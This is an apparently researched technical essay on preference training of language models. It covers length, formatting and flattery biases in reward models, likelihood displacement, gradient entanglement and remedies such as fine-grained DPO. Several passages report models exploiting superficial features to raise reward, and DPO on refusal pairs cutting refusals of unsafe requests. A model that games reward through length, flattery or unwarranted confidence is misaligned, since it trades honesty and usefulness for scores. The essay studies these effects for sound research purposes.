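With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a bonus of 1. Because the loss attributes part of the preference to length, the training signal starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the signal starts at 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs in which the shorter response won. The penalty corrects only for length, so a developer who also wants to correct for bold text or flattery needs a way to measure them.

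### Slight preferences and much longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets: answers to general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by votes (Stack), and dialogues in which a model wrote deliberately better and worse replies (RLCD). They compared responses of similar length from before and after RLHF to see how much of the gain in reward remained.

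| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average response before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Reward model's accuracy, before and after balancing lengths | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, before and after balancing | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

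On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers, although the labels favoured the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. The models seem to have learned length, the easy feature, and learned the others poorly. Saturation can't explain this, because by the earlier formula a yes-or-no cue that is right in 55.7% of pairs leaves about 99% of the training signal in place, and one that is right in 63.1% leaves 93%.

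Balancing the data is a version of the third test in the first table. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then fell almost to chance, so it had learned little except length. On Stack, accuracy also fell, but RLHF with the balanced reward model produced answers of only 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard RLHF answers 57% of the time. The Stack labels therefore contained something useful besides length. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which probably accounts for some of the drop in accuracy.

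Park and colleagues found the same growth in length with DPO. In a set of dialogues from Anthropic, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Despite these small differences, the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average.

In one run on the dialogues, most of this growth happened in the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. With a length penalty, the answers grew little at first, and the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher than without the penalty. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploited length and then failed to learn more complex features of the data.

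The claim about easy segments would predict this sequence, but another of their measurements makes saturation an unlikely cause. The models' log-ratios had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference dataset, while length explained 30% to 46% of the variation on answers the models wrote themselves. If length had supplied most of the margin during training, the log-ratios should have correlated with length on the dataset too. The win rate may have stalled because the model's answers had become so unlike the responses it trained on that its preferences no longer tracked quality.

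*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) better supports the idea that length competes with reasoning. Its modified DPO loss shortened responses by 10% to 40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning.

### Formatting and other habits

Length is the easiest feature to count, but correcting for it doesn't correct for the others. In the single-generator datasets of Curci and colleagues, the preferred response was longer in about 82% of pairs when both generators were Qwen models, but in 55% of pairs in one Olmo 2 dataset. Models trained on the Olmo 2 data still did poorly, so length can't have been the only problem.

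In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed formatting from responses and left everything else the same to test its effect. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. In ordinary preference data, people also tended to choose responses with these features, though their preference was usually weaker than GPT-4's.

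Very little data was enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest, which then preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. These made up only 0.7% of the data but raised the figure to 77.5%. The same amount of data raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs probably had such a large effect because the filtered dataset contained no counterexamples.

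Models trained with DPO then used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even when the reward model that supplied the labels had been trained on filtered data. Methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training increased their use further. A model can add a list to any answer, but improving the content takes a different change for each question.

To remove the bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and then used only the quality score. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.7%, while accuracy on its chat pairs fell by about one point. They had excluded test pairs in which only one response had the formatting, so the improvement suggests that the preference for formatting had made the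 model worse at judging reasoning. When they instead deleted every training pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data, and reasoning accuracy fell to 81.4%.

### Do models exaggerate the labels?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how reward models and people judged the same edited responses. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate the feature while keeping other qualities similar. Three annotators and four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data judged each pair. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the annotators' choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

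Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. When only one response in a Skywork pair had a list, the labels favoured that response 65.5% of the time, while models scored the edited response with a list higher 89.5% of the time. But this comparison can exaggerate the models' error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this difference would rank the response with a list higher in every pair with matching content, giving a win rate of 100%.

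Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases, because the reward models disagreed with the majority of annotators on more than half of the pairs. The disagreement over jargon may come from the training labels, which favoured the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, whereas annotators liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two responses. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise, and judges may be rewarding the expertise.

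A model can also become stylish without biased judges or a difference in learning speed. In the simplified model of DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*, the labels depend only on substance. The trained model can still come to rely on style, even if preferred responses are no more stylish on average, as long as differences in style correlate with differences in substance.

The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs with the same substance but different styles, and to mark each style as preferred half the time. A tie reduces the model's reliance on style in proportion to s × tanh(m/2), where s is the difference in style and m is the margin scaled by β. If the model already has no preference between the two responses, the margin is zero and the tie has no effect. In tests that included large language models, choosing ties by their margin or estimated effect needed fewer ties than random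 selection to reduce reliance on style by the same amount.

### Corrections that create new biases

Reward models no longer all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics questions and made them wordier but kept them correct. An older reward model gave the wordier answers higher scores, while some of the newest ones gave them lower scores. The lower scores also show a bias, since the answers were equally correct.

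Style still predicts the labels in some current test sets. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features associated with the labels. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest features were structural, mostly the length and formatting of the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore do well there partly by learning style. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs where style and quality conflict, including some in which users of a chatbot comparison site chose against the favoured style.

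Even a correction that works on such tests may only replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

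Their explanation is that expressed confidence also raises the reward, so once extra length no longer does, training increases confidence more. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the trained model writes different responses, in which the features occur in different combinations. They examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. Developers would have to measure several features, along with correctness, in the responses that the corrected model writes.

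### When length and structure carry quality

These corrections may remove some things worth keeping. Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer answer can be more informative, and one of their experiments supports this. They replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the SFT model 56% of the time, almost as often as ordinary RLHF did, with answers averaging 118 tokens. When they instead took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. If the judges had simply liked length, the longer answers should have done better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive text.

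Lists are another case in which the preference may be reasonable. Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators chose the edited responses with lists about as often as the reward models did. To reduce the models' biases, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with the annotators fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had agreed with people fairly well.

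A length penalty is especially likely to remove reasoning because reasoning takes tokens. In the kitchen example, "The island is about 95 cm high" is a complete answer without the calculation, so a model under a strong penalty could save most of its tokens by dropping the reasoning. Before choosing a penalty, developers need to know whether the extra tokens make answers more accurate or help the reader check them.

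### Labels that penalize good reasoning habits

The labels can also discourage useful reasoning. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops to check or redo an earlier step. For each problem, drawn from the mathematics benchmark MATH or the broader benchmark LiveBench, they generated answers and chose two correct ones, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, then picked the better answer, given either detailed instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better solution.

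| Answers compared | Instructions | Chose the answer without backtracking, LiveBench | Chose the answer without backtracking, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with it | Detailed | 52% | 78% |
| | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% | 72% |
| | Short | 70% | 78% |

The preference against backtracking persisted when Zhao and colleagues compared the shortest answers of each kind, so length alone didn't explain it. It was usually weaker with the detailed instructions, which suggests that instructions can change it. The study didn't test human annotators, who may care more or less about backtracking, but AI judges now supply many of the labels used for DPO.

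Each of these labels is defensible on its own. If two answers are both correct, most readers would prefer the one without false starts. But preference labels record only which answer won, not by how much. Suppose a model is given ten questions and can't predict which are tricky. On eight of them, answering directly is worth 1 and backtracking is worth 0.9 because it is slower to read. On the other two, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, and backtracking is still worth 0.9. Backtracking has the higher average value, 0.9 against 0.8, but loses 80% of the comparisons.

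Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pretrained model and any training method, some goal exists for which even unlimited, error-free preferences can lead to a result far below the best the model could achieve. In their analysis, the shortfall can grow with the number of strategies the model can choose from. This is a worst case and doesn't establish how much preference training harms reasoning in practice. Adding a small set of numerical ratings to the preferences is enough to limit the shortfall. Developers can also ask judges to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better, or tell them not to penalize backtracking.

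Training longer on the same labels would make this problem worse. Giving the reasoning segment more weight in the loss would too, because the model would learn sooner to avoid backtracking.

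## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Even if the labels reward good reasoning, training on them can make the preferred reasoning less likely. DPO's loss falls whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the preferred one, so the loss can improve while the average log-probability of the preferred responses drops. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

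Suppose a model answers the question about the kitchen island with these probabilities before and after training:

| Answer | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95 cm (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| About 45 cm (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.36 |

The margin is −0.69 + 3.00, or about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58. By DPO's measure the model has improved, but it now gives the preferred answer half as often. This displacement is benign if most of the 0.78 in "anything else" went to "Roughly 95 centimetres", but Razin and colleagues would call it catastrophic if it went to "Two metres".

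Displacement differs from under-training. When a line of reasoning is under-trained, its log-ratios stay near zero. They might be 1 in the preferred response and −1 in the rejected one, for a margin of 2. When it is displaced, the preferred version has become less likely, but the margin can still look like successful training. Log-ratios of −10 and −24, for example, give a margin of 14. More training may help with under-training and may make displacement worse. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check the preferred segment's log-ratio as well as the segment margin.

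### Training on No and getting Yes

Razin and colleagues began with the simplest case, a single prompt with two one-word answers. They took statements from the persona dataset that Im and Li also used, trained each model with SFT on the preferred word, and then trained it with DPO on one statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten statements.

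| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The last case is benign, since the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. In the other three, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. Others had attributed displacement to the SFT stage, limited model capacity, or large numbers of examples or tokens. Razin and colleagues found displacement with one example and one token, and also in models that had skipped SFT or were trained with IPO.

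Their explanation is geometric. A word's score is the dot product of the prompt's vector h with that word's row in the unembedding matrix W. To widen the gap between No and Never, DPO moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). Suppose the rows are (2, 0) for No, (3, 1) for Never and (−2, 0) for Yes, with the first number encoding how negative the word is. The direction is then (−1, −1), and a small step along it changes the scores in these proportions:

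- Yes: +2
- No: −2
- Never: −4

No gains on Never, as the loss requires, but Yes gains on both. Never is a stronger refusal than No, so a step from Never towards No is also a step towards Yes. Training changes the rows for No and Never as well, which helps No, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word y⁺ does worse the larger this quantity is:

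W(y⁺) · W(y⁻) + the sum over other words z of π(z | x) × W(z) · [W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)]

The first term is large when the two answers have similar rows. The second is large when words the model already gives high probability lie in the direction of the update.

### The CHES score

With longer responses, the vectors that the model computes along the way matter too. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors h from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

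CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means more similar responses and, according to their theory, more displacement. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, and one with H⁻ = (−1, 3) scores 0 − 10 = −10. Like distinguishability, the score depends on the model as well as the text.

They tested the score by taking sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and training models on each set. The higher a set's scores, the more displacement it produced. Preferred responses lost a great deal of probability in the high-scoring sets and gained some in the low-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

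They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in its training set, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Because the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests outside the training set. As with No and Never, training on preferences between two refusals had moved probability towards compliance.

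Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with none. Both kinds tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again. They divided H⁺ and H⁻ by the response lengths for this filtering because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer.

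DPO has often improved general instruction following, so they think displacement is probably mostly benign there, and they don't claim that it is usually harmful. Refusals may be unusually fragile because they depend so heavily on their opening words.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem in terms of gradients. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g⁻ that of the rejected response's. One small DPO step then has these effects:

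Change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C × (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

Change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C × (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

C is the learning rate times β times the training signal. The preferred response becomes more likely only if g⁺ · g⁻ is smaller than ‖g⁺‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if g⁺ · g⁻ is smaller than ‖g⁻‖². For example, if ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the dot product is 5, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −1 and that of the rejected one by −4, in units of C. The margin grows by 3 while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response had the longer gradient, both could become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which fits the falls in likelihood they saw when they trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries with DPO.

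The dot product tends to be large when the responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analyzed two responses of equal length that differ in a single token, as in the proof with one wrong sign. Before the sign, the pushes on the two proofs cancel, so nothing changes. The correct sign gains probability. After the sign, the proofs use the same tokens again, and DPO pushes each token's probability up in the correct proof and down in the flawed one. The contexts are so similar that both pushes act on nearly the same predictions. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model is less sure of the text after an error, which makes the downward push stronger. The correct proof therefore loses probability on every token after the sign.

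These losses can add up to more than the gain. Suppose the model gives plus and minus a probability of 0.5 each, and gives every later token 0.9 in the correct proof and 0.7 in the flawed one, with only one alternative token at each position. By the formulas of Yuan and colleagues, the log-probability of the correct sign rises by 1 unit and that of each later token in the correct proof falls by 0.04. With more than 25 later tokens, the correct proof as a whole becomes less likely, even though the correct sign becomes more likely.

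The researchers tested the prediction by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the preferred answer's probability fell, and it fell further with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were strongly aligned. The theory was only roughly right about whole responses. The preferred answers lost probability even though the measured gradients didn't violate the condition, possibly because the formulas hold only for very small steps.

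Yuan and colleagues also prove that a preferred one-token response always gains probability at the first step, but their proof keeps the vector h fixed and starts from a model that gives several tokens equal probability. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiment with No and Never, where, according to Razin and colleagues, probability moves to Yes because h changes.

### The squeezing effect

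Neither account fully explains why responses that have little in common with a training pair also lose probability. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which builds on work with Danica Sutherland, Ren (2025) attributes this to the softmax function. When training lowers the score of a rejected token, it also raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most probability, and the rest can lose probability even though their scores rise.

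The table shows one such step, of size 1, on the scores of four possible next tokens. Training acts only against the rejected one.

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.958 |
| Preferred | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.023 |
| Unrelated | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.018 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The preferred token loses more than half of its probability, and nearly all the probability that the other tokens lose goes to the most likely token. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely. An equal upward push on the preferred token at the same position would cancel the effect, but once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, the pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel.

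Ren tracked models of up to 3 billion parameters through DPO. After prolonged training, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, as did unrelated responses that the models had never seen. The only text that kept becoming more likely was made up of the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred response. Such a text need not be grammatical, and Ren suggests that its rising probability contributes to the repetitive output some models produce after DPO.

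Easy pairs may reduce the preferred answer's probability the most. The model has little left to learn from a rejected response it already considers very unlikely, but pushing that response down further also lowers the probability of other responses, including the preferred one. DPO's training signal shrinks for such pairs, though *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that it often doesn't shrink enough to prevent the effect in vision-language models.

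A calculation for one step may not describe a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took responses from a model at the end of DPO and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the update had moved the model towards those responses. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement came from the upward push on preferred text, and the downward push on rejected text had no clear effect. On prompts from a related dataset, the downward push moved the model away from its final responses early in training and towards them later. If squeezing steadily determined what the model ends up writing, the downward push should have moved the model towards its final responses throughout.

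### Remedies

Most remedies change how much weight the loss gives each response's gradient. In the example with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, suppose the preferred gradient gets r times the weight of the rejected one. The preferred response becomes more likely if r is above 5/4 = 1.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely if r is below 9/5 = 1.8. DPO fixes r at 1, which is too low for the preferred response to become more likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the range between the two limits the disentanglement band. It narrows as the directions of the two gradients become more similar and vanishes when they are the same.

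The oldest remedy raises r by adding a supervised term to the loss, so that the model also trains directly on the preferred response, as in SFT. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues on Reddit summaries, methods with an explicit term for the preferred response consistently made it more likely. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The supervised term can also raise r too far, because it stays constant while the preference signal shrinks. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a method of this type, often pushed r past the upper limit and made the rejected response more likely too.

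DPO-Positive acts only when it has to. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, had seen preferred responses lose probability in datasets where the two responses differ by few edits. Their loss is

Loss = −log σ(β × [LR(y⁺) − LR(y⁻)] − λ × max(0, −LR(y⁺)))

As long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Suppose the log-ratios are −10 for the preferred response and −30 for the rejected one, with β at 0.1. DPO's loss is 0.13, so training on the pair is almost finished. With λ at 0.5, DPO-Positive's loss is 3.05, so training on the pair continues until the preferred response recovers. However, the penalty depends on the preferred response's total log-ratio. If its description has gained 20 and its reasoning has lost 15, the total is 5 and there is no penalty.

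Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1, which makes r equal to 1/f. They prove that a step with this loss leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would whenever the two responses' gradients have a positive dot product, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller than with DPO.

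Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with different values of f and scored the results on MT-Bench. DPO scored 6.51, f = 0.9 scored 6.74 and f = 0.5 scored 6.12. With f = 0.95, the model gave the tokens of preferred test responses an average probability of about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO (geometric means, calculated from the perplexities they report), but it scored 6.44, slightly below DPO. Preventing a large displacement therefore did little to improve the answers, which supports the view that displacement is often benign in general chat data.

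Reward calibration, the method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts r during training to the middle of the band, which is the length of the rejected gradient divided by the length of the preferred one (3/2 = 1.5 in the example). It can be added to DPO or other losses, and it helped most where the original training had gone badly. *ACPO* (2026) also treats the two responses asymmetrically, in vision-language models. The log-ratio of the preferred response rose briefly and then declined under DPO, but it stayed fairly steady under ACPO, which put most of the optimization pressure on the rejected response.

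Two other remedies change the preference data or the SFT stage before DPO. Filtering by CHES score worked well for refusals but discarded at least 85% of the pairs, and Razin and colleagues didn't test whether it helps general instruction following. Ren trains on both the preferred and the rejected response during SFT. DPO then starts from a model in which the rejected response is fairly likely, which weakens the squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, the new model had been slightly worse.

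### Does reasoning lose more than style?

Reasoning seems especially prone to displacement because two attempts at a problem often share most of their text. If the rejected response about the kitchen had subtracted the 20 cm instead of adding it, both responses could continue with "so the island is about" and end with "cm high". According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the model would learn to prefer the plus sign, but the shared words after it would become less likely. This is harmless if the model writes "which makes it roughly 95 cm high" instead, but not if it becomes less likely to finish a correct calculation.

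In that analysis, though, a token's risk of becoming less likely depends on its position, not its function. A greeting that opens both responses is safe because it comes before the first difference. A shared offer of further help at the end comes after the difference, so it is as exposed as any line of a proof. If the responses open differently, one with "Happy to help with that" and the other with "Sure, let's take a look", a description that both share afterwards is exposed too. Reasoning would lose more probability than style mainly because it tends to come later and to share more text with the matching part of the other response.

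None of these studies measured that. The GPT-2 experiment used one-line sentiment labels, and the others tracked whole responses. The edit-distance test counts against a simple version of the argument. When Razin and colleagues trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with the fewest edits relative to their length, preferred responses mostly gained probability or lost only a little. Many of those pairs may be short answers with little text after the difference. In one example Yang and colleagues quote from the dataset, the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female."

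Benchmark scores are an indirect test of whether displacement mainly damages reasoning. If it does, preventing displacement should help most on tasks that require reasoning. The table shows the percent accuracy of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, without and with Chen and colleagues' reward calibration.

| Benchmark | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 22.7 | 60.9 |
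| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 11.7 | 30.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.1 | 44.8 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Science questions improved most, one of the two general reasoning tests improved a good deal, and the two mathematics tests, which require a written solution, hardly changed, so the gains don't match the division between reasoning and other abilities. The ARC score without calibration is about what guessing would give, so that run had probably failed more generally. With Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, calibration raised both mathematics scores by about one point, which is within the standard error.

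## Training segments with different weights

DPO-Shift and reward calibration change the balance between the preferred and the rejected response. If training favors easy segments at the expense of hard ones, developers can also change the balance within a response by giving its segments different weights in the loss. Shen and colleagues do this with fine-grained DPO (fDPO), which uses separate values of β for the description and the reasoning.

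### How fDPO sets β

The responses in the training data start with a description, followed by numbered reasoning steps and a conclusion, so they are easy to split into a description segment and a reasoning segment. An AI judge scores both segments of both responses. The description can earn up to 4 points for matching the picture, for example by mentioning all the relevant objects, and up to 4 for its spatial statements, which the judge checks against a depth map. The reasoning can earn up to 4 points for its logic and up to 4 for its spatial statements.

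Let Δ be a segment's score gap, the preferred score minus the rejected one. fDPO turns the two gaps into weights that add up to one:

w_reason = e^(λΔ_reason) / (e^(λΔ_desc) + e^(λΔ_reason))

w_desc = 1 − w_reason

The weights then raise one segment's β and lower the other's by the same amount:

β_reason = β × [1 + α(2w_reason − 1)]

β_desc = β × [1 + α(2w_desc − 1)]

Finally, each β multiplies its own segment margin in the loss:

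Loss = −log σ(β_desc × F_desc + β_reason × F_reason)

The setting λ determines how strongly the weights respond to the scores, and α limits how far each β can move. When α is 0.3, both β values stay between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original.

Suppose the two descriptions of the kitchen score 6 and 5, and the two lines of reasoning score 7 and 5. The gaps are 1 and 2. With λ at 0.6, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.65 and the description 0.35. If β is 0.1 and α is 0.3, β_reason is 0.109 and β_desc is 0.091. These values stay the same throughout training, even after the model has learned one of the segments.

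The formula gives more weight to the segment with the larger score gap, which in this data is consistently the reasoning. The appendices of Shen and colleagues describe the scoring, data and training settings, but don't report how fast either segment's margin grows. The claim that descriptions are easier to optimize is therefore based on the judge's scores for the training responses. Since whole responses with larger quality gaps tend to be learned faster, fDPO may be adding weight to the segment the model was already learning faster.

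### Results on spatial questions

Shen and colleagues tested the method on SpatialRGPT-Bench, which has 657 comparison questions, such as which of two objects is taller, and 749 questions mainly about quantities such as distances. A numeric answer counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Comparisons | Numeric questions |
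|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.7 | 37.1 |
| SFT, then plain DPO | 91.4 | 68.2 |
| SFT, then fDPO | 95.5 | 77.3 |

Plain DPO accounts for 31 of the 40 points gained on numeric questions. These questions depend most on reasoning, because the model usually has to estimate several lengths and combine them. If plain DPO had taught the model little except better descriptions, it would be unlikely to almost double accuracy on them. But a better description can also lead to a better estimate, and the benchmark scores only the final answers, so it can't show which segment improved.

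The gains also vary by question type. On questions about direction, plain DPO raised accuracy from 46.7% to 93.5%, and fDPO added less than a point. On questions about horizontal distance, fDPO added 15.6 points.

Further tests varied α and λ on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives simple averages over the six types of numeric question, calculated from the published figures. Plain DPO averages 57.9.

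| α (λ = 0.6) | Accuracy | λ (α = 0.3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.8 | 0.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.2 | 64.6 | 0.4 | 65.4 |
| 0.3 | 67.8 | 0.6 | 67.8 |
| 0.4 | 66.8 | 0.8 | 65.6 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the decline at α = 0.4 to excessive focus on reasoning at the expense of the description. The result at α = 0.1 is more surprising. Accuracy is 3.9 points higher than with plain DPO, even though no β differs from the original by more than 10%, a change that could hardly undo much crowding out.

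Some of the differences may be noise. When λ rose from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy on questions about width fell from 65.4% to 54.7%, while accuracy on questions about height stayed the same. The main results use the setting that scored best in these tests, and both sets of results come from the same benchmark. For plain DPO, the paper reports only one setting per model size, so the comparison probably favours fDPO somewhat.

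### The 24-and-6 example with fDPO

In the earlier example, plain DPO produced a margin of 24 for the description and 6 for the reasoning, because the description's squared gradient length, k_desc, was four times the reasoning's, k_reason. Under fDPO, the two margins grow in the ratio β_desc × k_desc to β_reason × k_reason. The table shows the result when training runs until u, the value inside σ, reaches 3, as before. fDPO needs more steps to reach that point, so the last column gives the reasoning margin after as many steps as plain DPO needs.

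| Loss | Description margin | Reasoning margin | Reasoning margin after equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 24.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| fDPO, reasoning's score gap larger by 1 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| fDPO, largest possible difference in weights | 23.0 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

Both fDPO rows use α = 0.3, and the first uses λ = 0.6. Even at the formula's limit, the reasoning's margin is less than half the description's. The two margins would be equal only if β_reason were four times β_desc, which requires an α above 0.6, and the highest α tested was 0.4.

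In DPO, β determines both how strongly training updates the model and how much margin is enough. Raising β for the reasoning can therefore strengthen training on that segment, even though a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

In the 24-and-6 example, only the first role affects the split, and a larger β_reason gives the reasoning a larger share of each step. The second role matters if the dataset also contains pairs with identical descriptions. In those pairs, only the reasoning margin contributes to u, so reaching u = 3 takes a margin of 30 when β_reason is 0.1 but only 23 when it is 0.13. The same weights can therefore speed up the learning of reasoning early on but leave it with a smaller margin at the end.

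### What a gain from weighting proves

A better result with weighted segments doesn't prove that the easy segment had been crowding out the hard one. At least two other explanations could hold even if all the segments were equally easy to learn.

Segment scores add information that preference labels leave out. If one response wins because of its description and another because of its reasoning, the labels look the same, but the segment scores show which part made the difference. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO already benefited from the judge, because they generated eight responses to each question and paired the ones with the highest and lowest total scores. Only fDPO also used how the total was divided between the segments.

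The other explanation is that the weights change the strength of the whole update. The two β values in fDPO always average to β, but the segments differ in length. If the description has 100 tokens with a weight of 0.7 and the reasoning has 300 tokens with a weight of 1.3, the average weight per token is 1.15. Plain DPO with a different β or learning rate might then produce some of the same gain.

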